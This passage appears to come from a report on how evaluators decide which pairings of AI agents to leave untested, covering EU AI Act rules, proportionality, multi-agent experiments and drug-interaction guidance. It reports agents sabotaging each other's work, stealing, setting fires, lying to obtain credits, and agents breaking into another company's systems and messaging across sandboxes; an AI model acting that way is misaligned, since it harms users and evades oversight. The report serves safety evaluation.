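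Replies may not be the most important contact between agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* looks at posts that share risky instructions and at how other accounts respond. In a hypothetical case, one agent recommends a command that frees disk space by deleting log files, a second replies that this is a bad idea, and a third runs the command on its owner's computer without replying. The public record would contain only the harmless exchange between the first two.

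Whether such a post does any damage depends on the tools and permissions of the agent that reads it. An agent that can only write on Moltbook might repeat the bad advice, while one that can also use a terminal might follow it. Posting on one site can therefore be an interaction that matters for safety. A count of posts shows that a channel for such interactions exists, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur.

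If thousands of agents read the same popular account, one harmful instruction can reach all of them on the same day, much as the OpenAI agents' message board connected hundreds of agents at once. An evaluator would learn more from giving each agent a page of posts that contains a harmful instruction than from testing pairs one at a time. Guessing which accounts to test would also be hard, because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found none that stayed dominant over time.

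### The records to ask a platform for

Amazon and Moltbook both hold records that outsiders lack. An evaluator who wants to use a platform as evidence should ask for its records, or for totals if the platform won't release individual ones.

The most useful records are access logs that cover reading as well as writing. For Moltbook, they would show which accounts loaded a post before it disappeared from view. For Amazon, they would show which parts of a customer's account an agent opened or changed, and whether Amazon's own assistant later used the same information. The evaluator should also ask how long the platform keeps the logs, because a search of one month's records can't support a claim about a year.

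The logs are hard to interpret unless the platform identifies which visitors are agents. The platform should explain how it does this and report how many agents it has verified and how many visitors only claim to be agents. It should also give its detection rate from test visits and the agent version used in them. If the exclusion concerns underlying models, the platform also needs to record which model each agent runs on, because an owner's description of an agent isn't enough.

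If the platform bans an agent, the evaluator needs *enforcement records* that list each block the platform introduced, the visits it stopped and any times the agent got through again. Amazon's lawyers have presented in court only the parts of this information that help their case.

Each record needs its own date, because a platform can have a rule long before it blocks a particular agent, as Amazon did with Muse. If an exclusion relies on a ban, the most important date is when a test last showed that the block stops the current version of the agent.

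## Intended use and foreseeable interaction in the EU's AI rules

Amazon used its terms to state which agents may visit its store. Developers make similar statements when they describe what their agents are for. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applications and states in the instructions that it is meant for applications people wrote themselves. An evaluator might cite those instructions as a reason not to test the agent with the AI assistants that some applicants use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines two terms relevant to this argument.

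### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Both terms appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page that reproduces the Act's definitions. *Intended purpose* is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including where and how the system is meant to be used. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The intended use is the one the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.

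*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". Despite the name, nobody has to do anything wrong. For example, an employer who unknowingly gives the ranking agent an application written by an AI assistant is using the agent outside its stated purpose, and the assistant is part of the cause.

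The definition therefore covers some pairings, and it undercuts the evaluator's argument. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so proving that the provider didn't intend an interaction can't prove that it was unforeseeable.

A stated purpose still helps to decide whether a system legally counts as high-risk. But under the draft guidelines, "merely asserting" that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes them. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit its use, the intended purpose will also include high-risk uses.

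The guidelines aren't binding and they concern classification, so they apply to the choice of tests only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. If the provider advertised on its sales page that the ranking agent could handle large numbers of AI-written applications, an evaluator could hardly cite the instructions as evidence that the agent would never receive any.

### Duties on systems and duties on models

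The Act regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them, and an agent product is normally a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that many agents may not be high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as employment. The agent that ranks job applications would probably qualify, but an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't.

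Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, including the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 15, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". The provider of the ranking agent therefore can't ignore applicants' assistants just because its instructions don't mention them. But neither article specifies which other agents to include in a test.

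These duties don't apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It also reports that the draft guidelines treat connected agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent summarises job applications and another ranks the summaries, their provider may have to assess them together, even if it gives each agent a separate, harmless purpose.

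The duties on models are already in force, but they cover far fewer companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate *systemic risk*. Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. One unfairly ranked application falls well short of this definition, but a group of agents breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, comes much closer.

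The rules also divide duties among companies that each have only part of the evidence needed to justify leaving a pairing untested. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers usually have more technical expertise, while the companies that build and use agents know more about how they are deployed. A model provider may be able to measure how its model behaves with another agent but have little idea how often the two meet. An employer may know that half its job applications come from AI assistants but have no way to examine the model.

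A provider's stated limits on use can make testing harder. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider must then help by sharing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider is released from this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. That statement doesn't make the two agents in a pairing any less likely to meet, but it leaves the company that now has to test them with less information.

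### Code of Practice provisions that bear on pairings

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their binding duties under Article 55. It is part of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, and they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The whole Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show they comply by other means.

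The chapter requires signatories to consider interaction when they identify systemic risks, but it doesn't require a provider to test any particular pair of agents. The possible sources of risk they must consider include "colluding" with other AI systems, failures to coordinate with them, and conflict. For each risk identified, the provider then develops *risk scenarios*, which describe how the harm might come about.

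Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion isn't one of them. A provider could consider collusion, find no plausible scenario in which it contributes to a systemic risk, and run no tests with two agents. The provider would still have to explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and how they will build it into their systems.

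#### The expected use context

Measure 3.2 of the chapter requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3 requires these evaluations to match the model's expected use context, such as the tools and surrounding software it will have. The provider must account for integrations that are planned or under consideration. It must also account for existing integrations of similar models that it knows about, if it "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

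This is the closest the European Commission's chapter comes to a rule on exclusions, and it requires the provider to justify them. Suppose a company is about to release a coding model. The public record of Copilot reviewing Codex's pull requests shows that similar models work alongside other vendors' reviewing agents. To leave such agents out of the use context, the company would need grounds for thinking that its customers won't use them. Stating that its model is meant for human reviewers would not be enough.

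One weakness of the rule is that it covers only integrations the provider knows about, which could reward a provider for not looking for others. The chapter partly counters this by requiring providers to gather market information and monitor their models after release, and it suggests searching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Another weakness is that Appendix 3 mentions tools and surrounding software but not other agents. It seems reasonable to include agents, since the chapter elsewhere counts other AI systems among a model's tools, but this is an interpretation.

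#### When the assessment needs an update

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a *Model Report* that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A provider could use this part to list events that would trigger a review, such as another vendor's agent gaining the power to approve code from the provider's agent.

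The table lists the main events and intervals that lead to an update. The first three are examples of grounds for believing that something has materially undermined the original explanation.

| Event or interval | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially | Update the Model Report |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially | Update the Model Report, before release if the change is deliberate |
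| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | Update the Model Report |
| Six months pass, for the provider's most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report, with some exceptions |
| Twelve months pass, or earlier if there are grounds for concern | Assess the provider's whole safety framework, including expected use over the next 12 months |

As an exception to the six-month rule, a provider can skip the update if the model's own capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed. The launch of Moltbook changed which agents many assistants could interact with, but it didn't change any model, so a provider relying on the six-month interval might not have reconsidered any pairings. It would have had to notice the new use on its own and treat it as a material change.

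The AI Office receives the full version of these reports, but providers publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside evaluators may therefore never find out which combinations of agents a provider decided not to test.

### The argument from proportionality

The best legal argument for leaving tests out comes from *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The article draws on workshops convened by the AI Office, where several of its authors work, though they write in a personal capacity. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a regulator may not impose a burden that is excessive for its objective. Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to the evaluations that a regulator may require of model providers, which must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

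A *suitable* evaluation provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the evaluation reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, relates to the specific risk and follows sound measurement practice. For example, a test that every model passes is of little use because it can't detect a difference.

An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and how far it intrudes on the provider's business, for instance by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

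Even a suitable and necessary evaluation may not be *balanced*, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. The balance depends on the probability and severity of the harm, the confidence in those estimates and the provider's resources. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far the provider created its own constraints. For example, a company that allowed one week for testing before a launch would have little ground to complain that a two-week test was too slow.

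They recommend testing in tiers, starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. A test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. If the model can't exploit a flaw even with this help, it probably can't find one unaided. If it succeeds, the evaluator has learned less and may move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive.

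The simple test can rule out a risk because it is easier than the real task. Simple tests of two agents aren't always easier than real conditions. Two agents may exchange nothing in a bare sandbox because it lacks the shared cache they would have used in deployment. An evaluator can use a simple test to dismiss a pairing only if the test makes a harmful interaction easier than it would be in practice.

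### The three tests applied to the job-application agents

Mougan and colleagues write about models rather than hiring systems and don't discuss pairings, so the extension to paired hiring agents here is this report's own. Suppose an evaluator is considering a live test in which an applicant's assistant writes an application and the ranking agent scores it. Running it 20 times for each of 200 fictional applicants would take 4,000 runs of both agents. The evaluator would then compare the scores with those for applications written by people with the same qualifications.

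The test is probably suitable because it measures whether applicants gain or lose by using an assistant. It would be less suitable if applicants for these jobs almost never used one, since it would then reflect rare conditions. The evaluator therefore needs some evidence at this stage of how likely contact is, perhaps from a survey of applicants.

It is harder to argue that the live test is necessary. The assistant submits the application without seeing the score, so it can't respond to the ranking agent. The evaluator could store 200 applications written by the assistant and give each to the ranking agent 20 times. This would still take 4,000 runs of the ranking agent but only 200 of the assistant, and would provide nearly the same information. A regulator applying the second test should therefore not insist on the live version.

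The answer would change if the employer added a chat interview. The assistant could then adapt to each question, so stored answers would no longer be an adequate substitute. Adding the interview should trigger a review.

Whether even the cheaper test is balanced depends on who has to run it. Four thousand runs seem reasonable for a vendor whose customers rank a million applications a year, but may be too many for a start-up with one small customer. The start-up could begin with 20 applications written to exploit the ranking agent as effectively as possible. If these barely changed the scores, testing ordinary applications from an assistant would be a lower priority.

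The two agents may still meet thousands of times a day. The evaluator can leave out the live test because another test is nearly as good and takes fewer resources, and should record that reason. It would be false to write that the agents are "unlikely to interact", and writing "not intended" would not explain why the live test was left out.

### The precautionary counterargument

Mougan and colleagues also give a reason to continue testing in the same article. They describe the *precautionary principle* as binding in EU administrative law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a possible serious harm. They reconcile it with proportionality by having evaluators continue through the tiers until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They give this aim considerable weight in the balancing test.

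The Code of Practice also includes the principle, particularly for systemic risks that the available data are too poor to assess fully. Signatories agree to consider likely growth in adoption as well as its current level. This counts against leaving a pairing untested on the basis of old figures for how often the agents interact. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data on code review between AI products, an evaluator who expected the early 2025 rate to continue would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than 400 by the third quarter.

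Evaluators who take a precautionary approach will find it hard to know when to stop testing. They have poor data on contact between agents for nearly every pairing, so if missing data always required another test, they could exclude almost none. Mougan and colleagues don't set a numerical threshold for adequate confidence, and they accept that weighing information against burden is an unsolved problem.

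Precaution should matter most when two agents would cause severe harm if they interacted and the probability that they will interact is unknown. For example, an evaluator has good reason to keep investigating two agents that could together shut down a hospital's records system, even without evidence that they ever interact.

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Testing two agents together helps to show what happens when they interact, but provides very little information about how often they do. If that frequency is the main uncertainty, a month of suitable logs could improve the risk estimate more than another 4,000 test runs.

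### Can "not intended" ever establish "not foreseeable"?

A statement of purpose can't justify leaving a pairing untested on its own, but it can contribute if something enforces it. If a hospital restricts its invoice agent to an approved list of services, that technical restriction is evidence that other interactions are unlikely, and the stated purpose helps explain why the restriction is there. A vendor that merely writes "do not connect to other agents" in a manual does much less to limit what its agent can reach, especially since agents already interact through shared calendars and documents without anyone planning it.

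The Act's definition does not set a probability above which an interaction becomes reasonably foreseeable, or specify how precisely someone must have been able to foresee it. Almost any interaction could therefore count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically it is described. In December 2025, few people could have predicted Moltbook, but it was predictable that two assistants with internet access might read each other's posts somewhere.

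A sensible middle course is to describe the interaction by its channel, such as "public pages that both agents can read and write to". This is specific enough to design a test around and doesn't require guessing which site will become popular.

The range of foreseeable interactions also grows as incidents become public. Before July 2026, a provider might have argued that it could not foresee agents in separate sandboxes using a package cache to post messages to each other. That argument is much weaker now, even for a provider whose own agents have never done it. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a similar model can be grounds for an update, so one company may need to review an exclusion because of an incident at another.

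An interaction can be foreseeable but very unlikely, and a provider that has to consider it doesn't necessarily have to test it. Good evidence that the agents are unlikely to interact, and that the harm would be modest if they did, can justify leaving the test out. The developer's stated purpose is a poor substitute for evidence of either.

### Guidance and enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, so it will probably have to choose its cases carefully.

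By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers about risk assessments could show whether either company now tests combinations of agents that it used to leave out. But none of the reported questions is directly about untested pairings, and a request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the rules.

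The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers who inside a company should own, monitor and check its handling of systemic risk. A provider could use it to decide who approves leaving an agent pairing untested, but not to judge whether that decision is sound. Uuk reports that members of an advisory forum on the AI Act discussed AI agents in November as a possible subject for future work.

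Transparency guidelines from July 2026 may leave some contact between agents harder to see. Since August, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that this duty doesn't cover systems that communicate only with other machines. Content meant solely for communication between machines is also exempt from the requirement to mark AI-generated material. An evaluator therefore can't treat the absence of such notices or marks as evidence that two agents never exchanged anything.

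The draft guidelines on high-risk systems could also change. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues had described it as unsettled how much weight a provider's stated intent carries, and the draft resolves this only for classification. An evaluator who relies on the draft should record its date and check the final wording on disclaimers and connected agents before renewing an exclusion.

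## What multi-agent experiments show about the cost of omitting a pairing

If an evaluator excludes a pairing and the two agents do interact, the evaluator may still have missed very little. If untested pairings behave like tested ones, the existing results already show roughly what to expect. The GitHub data gave some support for this assumption, since merge conflicts were not clearly more common between agents from different vendors than between agents from the same vendor. Experiments on other kinds of failure give less reason for confidence in it.

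The boldest extrapolation is from agents tested alone to agents in a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models.

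### Copies of Claude with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's researchers also studied copies of one model with conflicting instructions, a situation inspired by behaviour they had seen in real deployments. In each run, three agents had four hours to move the same Python program to another language, and each had a different target language. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine and could reach the program on a fourth. None knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model.

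All of the models tested began to sabotage the other agents' work. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's.

The models differed mainly in how the fight ended. The researchers counted a run as settled by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to end it. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

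An evaluator who had tested three copies of Opus 4.6 would therefore have badly mispredicted the behavior of three copies of Mythos 5, even though both groups would appear in a list of products as Claude Code paired with itself.

The 98% also overstates how safe Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for, so a truce that is good for the server can still be a poor outcome for two of the three users.

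Anthropic named five models in the results of this experiment. They can form 35 different trios if repeats are allowed, but the researchers ran only the five in which all three agents were the same model. The results don't support estimating the truce rate of a mixed trio, such as one copy of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 4.6, by averaging the two models' rates. A truce needs all three agents to agree, so a single agent that keeps fighting can prevent one. But Mythos 5 might also lock the other two out before they did much damage. The data are compatible with this trio being calmer than three copies of Opus 4.6 or just as bad.

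Copies of one model also share habits, so testing them together is a poor substitute for testing other pairings. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a project branch with the same name. Agents from different vendors would probably choose the same name less often, but they might misunderstand each other more. Anthropic expects behaviour in deployment to be more varied, partly because the agents "won't all be Claudes".

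The number of copies matters too. In the game-building experiments, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Testing two copies may therefore reveal little about how 80 would behave at a company.

### Emergence World and its one mixed town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) did mix agents from different vendors, in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents hold votes, write blogs and trade credits, and the rules forbid theft, violence and arson. Agents need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out.

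Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents in the same ten roles. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

An evaluator could have used the single-model towns to predict how many agents would survive in the mixed one, and that prediction can be checked. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, and none survived in the other two. If each agent had fared as its model did among copies of itself, five agents would have survived in the mixed town (two Claude and three Gemini), but only three did.

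The table shows how often each model's agents punched another agent, stole credits or set fire to a building, as a share of all their actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate among copies of itself | Rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

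If each model's agents had committed violations at the same rate per action in the mixed town as they did among copies of themselves, the total would have been roughly 385. Akkil and colleagues counted 237. About two-thirds of the difference comes from Grok, whose agents committed 10 violations instead of the predicted 105 or so. Extrapolating from the same-model results also overestimated survival.

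The single-model results would have been an even worse guide to lying in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues used an AI classifier to find possible deceptions, then checked them against the towns' records. Typically, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when its account showed otherwise. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases of this kind, with 18, while the Gemini town had five confirmed deceptions of any kind. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were responsible for 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions and Claude agents for none. The three Gemini agents there told twice as many confirmed lies as all ten agents in the Gemini town. These counts are lower bounds, and the classifier was itself a Gemini model, so it may have missed more in some towns than in others, but an evaluator who used the single-model results to decide which agents to watch for lying would still have watched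 the wrong ones.

#### The limits of one mixture

The mixed town shows that results from single-model groups can fail to carry over to mixed groups. All four models were present throughout, so any of the six cross-vendor pairings could have produced the change in Grok's behaviour. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere they describe the majority in the same town as "high-violation".

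The drop may also be partly due to roles, since Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues say that violation rates vary with the model, not the role. Their main evidence is that the risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, and two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. Something other than the model clearly mattered, whether it was the role, the agent's history or luck.

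The evidence that a well-behaved model behaves worse among badly behaved ones is even weaker. Claude's violation rate rose from zero to 0.04% because one agent committed three violations, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call the influence of the surrounding population *normative drift* and argue that testing models in isolation is not enough to certify safety. The Grok and Gemini results support this argument better than the Claude result does.

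Ten places can be filled from four models in 286 combinations, and the study covers five. Akkil and colleagues ran each of the five several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but the exact numbers varied and the published figures come from one run of each. To save money, they used cheaper models than the vendors' flagships. The rates also would not apply to an office, because the agents' instructions listed punching as a way to gain influence, while noting that it was a crime.

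A follow-up could run six towns with five agents from each of two vendors, swap the roles halfway through the runs, and repeat each town enough times to measure the variation. That would begin to show how a particular pairing affects behaviour. With only the existing mixture, an evaluator can say only that some combination of these models changes their behaviour. This is a reason to test mixed pairings, but it doesn't identify which to test first.

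### The same agents in a different order

A test may need to specify more than which agents are paired. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, kept the agents the same and changed only the order in which they acted. Four agents, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, considered each of 5,760 invented loan applications. All four used the same model. Each agent saw the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision. Four agents can act in 24 orders.

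With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order of the agents, or from about 2,100 approved applications to 5,500. The rate was generally lower when the risk manager or the regulator went first. Random variation can't explain the gap, because with so many applications it would normally move the rate by only about one percentage point.

The exact figure is less certain. The 59 points come from the paper's summary of all 24 orders, but the main text also gives a range from 67% to above 95% for small models, less than half as wide. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the summary gives 21.7 points and the main text 14. Order mattered a great deal in both sets of figures, but an evaluator who quotes the 59 points should mention the discrepancy.

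Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such problems worse. In their experiments, agents on the large models agreed with each other over 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, while agents on the small model agreed about 90% of the time. But the range of approval rates was much narrower for the large models, so the problem shrank by that measure. None of the models was close to the frontier in 2026, and all the decisions were about credit. The results are therefore better evidence that order can matter than of how much it matters in current products.

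In another setup, the four agents judged each application separately and another agent combined their opinions. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The large model approved 81.7%, close to its average of 83.1% when the agents took turns. An evaluator who knew only that four copies of Llama 3.2 3B would assess a loan could plausibly have predicted almost any approval rate above a third.

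Order also matters in code review. Copilot often reviews Codex's pull requests, and a test in which Codex reviews Copilot's would examine a different interaction between the same two products. If the order matters for every pair of different products in the AI Agent Index, the 435 pairs become 870 tests. An evaluator can cut this number by finding out which order customers use. The record of an exclusion should state which agent acts first, whose work each agent sees and which agent makes the final decision, because evidence about one arrangement may not apply to another.

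### How researchers choose the agents they test together

The student survey of 32 multi-agent evaluation papers suggests that researchers tend to start from a task or game and then assign models to the roles. Of the 32 papers, 26 measure whether agents with the same goal fail to coordinate. Roughly half cover conflict, and only five cover collusion, all through party games. The search found no multi-agent evaluation for most of the serious threats that AI companies plan for.

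The survey counts two copies of one model under different names as two agents, so a paper can qualify without pairing different models. The survey sorts papers by type of failure and threat. It does not record which models each paper combined or why, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the 32 papers had deployment evidence for leaving pairings out.

The reasons in the three newer studies are easier to compare.

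| Study | Agents tested together | Main omissions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (conflicting instructions) | Three copies of one Claude model | Mixed Claude models, other vendors' models | None |
| Akkil and colleagues | Ten copies of one model, and one mixture of four models | Two-vendor towns and other mixtures | None, though they plan to vary models and populations |
| Akkil and colleagues | Cheaper models from four vendors | Flagship models | Cost |
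| Bajaj and colleagues | Four copies of one model | Different models in one sequence | To isolate the effect of order |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Eight orders of Qwen 2.5 72B | The other 16 orders | Computing cost |

None of these studies omitted a pairing because the agents were unlikely to meet. Anthropic's researchers did consider deployment, but they used it to decide what to include. This isn't a fault in the studies, since a researcher measuring the effect of order, for example, has good reason to hold the model constant.

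Bajaj and colleagues set a good example with Qwen for evaluators who have to cut a test short. They chose the eight orders in advance, had each role go first and last at least twice, and published their reason for stopping there. The missing orders could only widen the range, so the 21 points they found for Qwen are a minimum. The paper is less helpful about Mistral 7B, which its main text lists among the models evaluated. The results cover only the Llama and Qwen models, and a reader can't tell what happened to Mistral.

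### Testing an extrapolation before relying on it

An evaluator can check whether results carry over to untested pairings by predicting the results for some of them and then testing those. Suppose the evaluator has tested each of 30 products with a copy of itself and wants to use those results for the 435 pairs of different products. They could draw ten of the 435 at random, write down the predicted failure rate for each, decide how large an error they would accept, and run the tests. Drawing at random helps avoid testing only familiar pairs, which an evaluator choosing by hand would be likely to pick.

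Ten correct predictions out of ten would be fairly weak support. If the predictions were wrong for a quarter of all pairs, a random sample of ten would miss all of those pairs about 6% of the time. After 30 correct predictions out of 30, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the method is wrong for no more than about one pair in ten. That may be good enough when the worst outcome is a merge conflict. But it could leave up to about 40 wrongly predicted pairs, which is too many if any of them could take down a hospital's records system.

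Evaluators also have to repeat the check for each kind of failure. In Emergence World, Gemini's rate of violence, theft and arson among copies of itself was a fair guide to its rate alongside other models, but this was not true of lying. An evaluator who had confirmed the method only on violence and then applied it to lying would have misjudged how often Gemini lied alongside other models.

### Access to rivals' models

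This kind of check requires access to both agents, and evaluators sometimes omit a pairing only because they lack that access. But commercial sensitivity explains fewer of the gaps above than one might expect. Anthropic can run Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 on the same server without anyone's permission. Akkil and colleagues combined four vendors' models in one town through APIs available to any paying customer.

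The barrier is higher for models that a company hasn't released, or for released models with their safeguards switched off, as in OpenAI's July tests. A company has good reason not to let a competitor examine either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from a conference in Singapore, say that research on managing AI's risks is often of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". A joint test of two unreleased agents could easily fall within that exception. The statement gives no example of a company blocking a test for this reason, so how often this happens is unknown.

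OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a partial solution. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

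Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) described the companies as reportedly still negotiating. Two days later, Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the deal had reached the contracts stage and then fallen through. The Information's headline, that the companies "neared" a deal, fits both accounts. OpenAI had said the week before that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), but that is a much broader claim. None of these reports describes a signed agreement, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the two companies are testing each other's models under one.

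Even a signed agreement might not have covered any pairings. On the reported terms, OpenAI would have looked for weaknesses in Claude and Anthropic for weaknesses in GPT, and each could have done so without running the two together. The companies would have had to agree separately to put both agents in one environment and give them something to share. If the promise not to keep data applied to transcripts, it could also have made it harder to repeat a test after a model update and compare the results. The limit to commercial models would have excluded the research model that most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running.

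## How drug regulators decide which combinations need no study

Drug developers had to choose which combinations to leave untested long before evaluators of AI agents did. Patients often take several medicines at once, and one medicine can change how the body handles another. *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts that testing every possible combination in people "is not feasible". The guidance was developed by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. The guidance isn't binding, and a company can justify another approach.

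M12 covers drug interactions that involve enzymes, which break drugs down, or transporter proteins, which move drugs into and out of cells. In M12, the drug that causes an interaction is the *precipitant* and the drug it affects is the *object*. Developers study a new drug in both roles.

### One drug to stand for a class

To find out whether other drugs could affect how the body eliminates a new drug, the developer first runs laboratory tests to identify the enzymes that break it down, usually starting with seven from the cytochrome P450 (CYP) family. A study in people then traces how the body eliminates the dose. If one enzyme accounts for at least 25% of the drug's elimination, the developer generally needs a clinical study of the drug taken with another that blocks that enzyme.

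The developer can test the new drug with one *index drug*, whose effect on the enzyme is well understood and predictable, instead of with every drug that blocks the enzyme. For the enzyme CYP3A, one choice is the antifungal itraconazole, a strong inhibitor. The developer measures the new drug's *exposure*, the area under a graph of its concentration in the blood over time, with and without itraconazole. If itraconazole makes no difference, the developer can generally assume that no other CYP3A inhibitor will. But a negative result can also mean that the laboratory work identified the wrong enzyme, so the developer may have to look for another.

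To study the new drug as a precipitant, the developer measures how strongly it inhibits each of the seven enzymes in the laboratory. The guideline rules out ordinary, reversible inhibition if

K<sub>i,u</sub> > 50 × C<sub>max,u</sub>

K<sub>i,u</sub> is the inhibition constant, which is lower for a stronger inhibitor. C<sub>max,u</sub> is the highest concentration the drug reaches in the blood at the highest recommended dose. The "u" means that both values count only drug not bound to other molecules, such as blood proteins.

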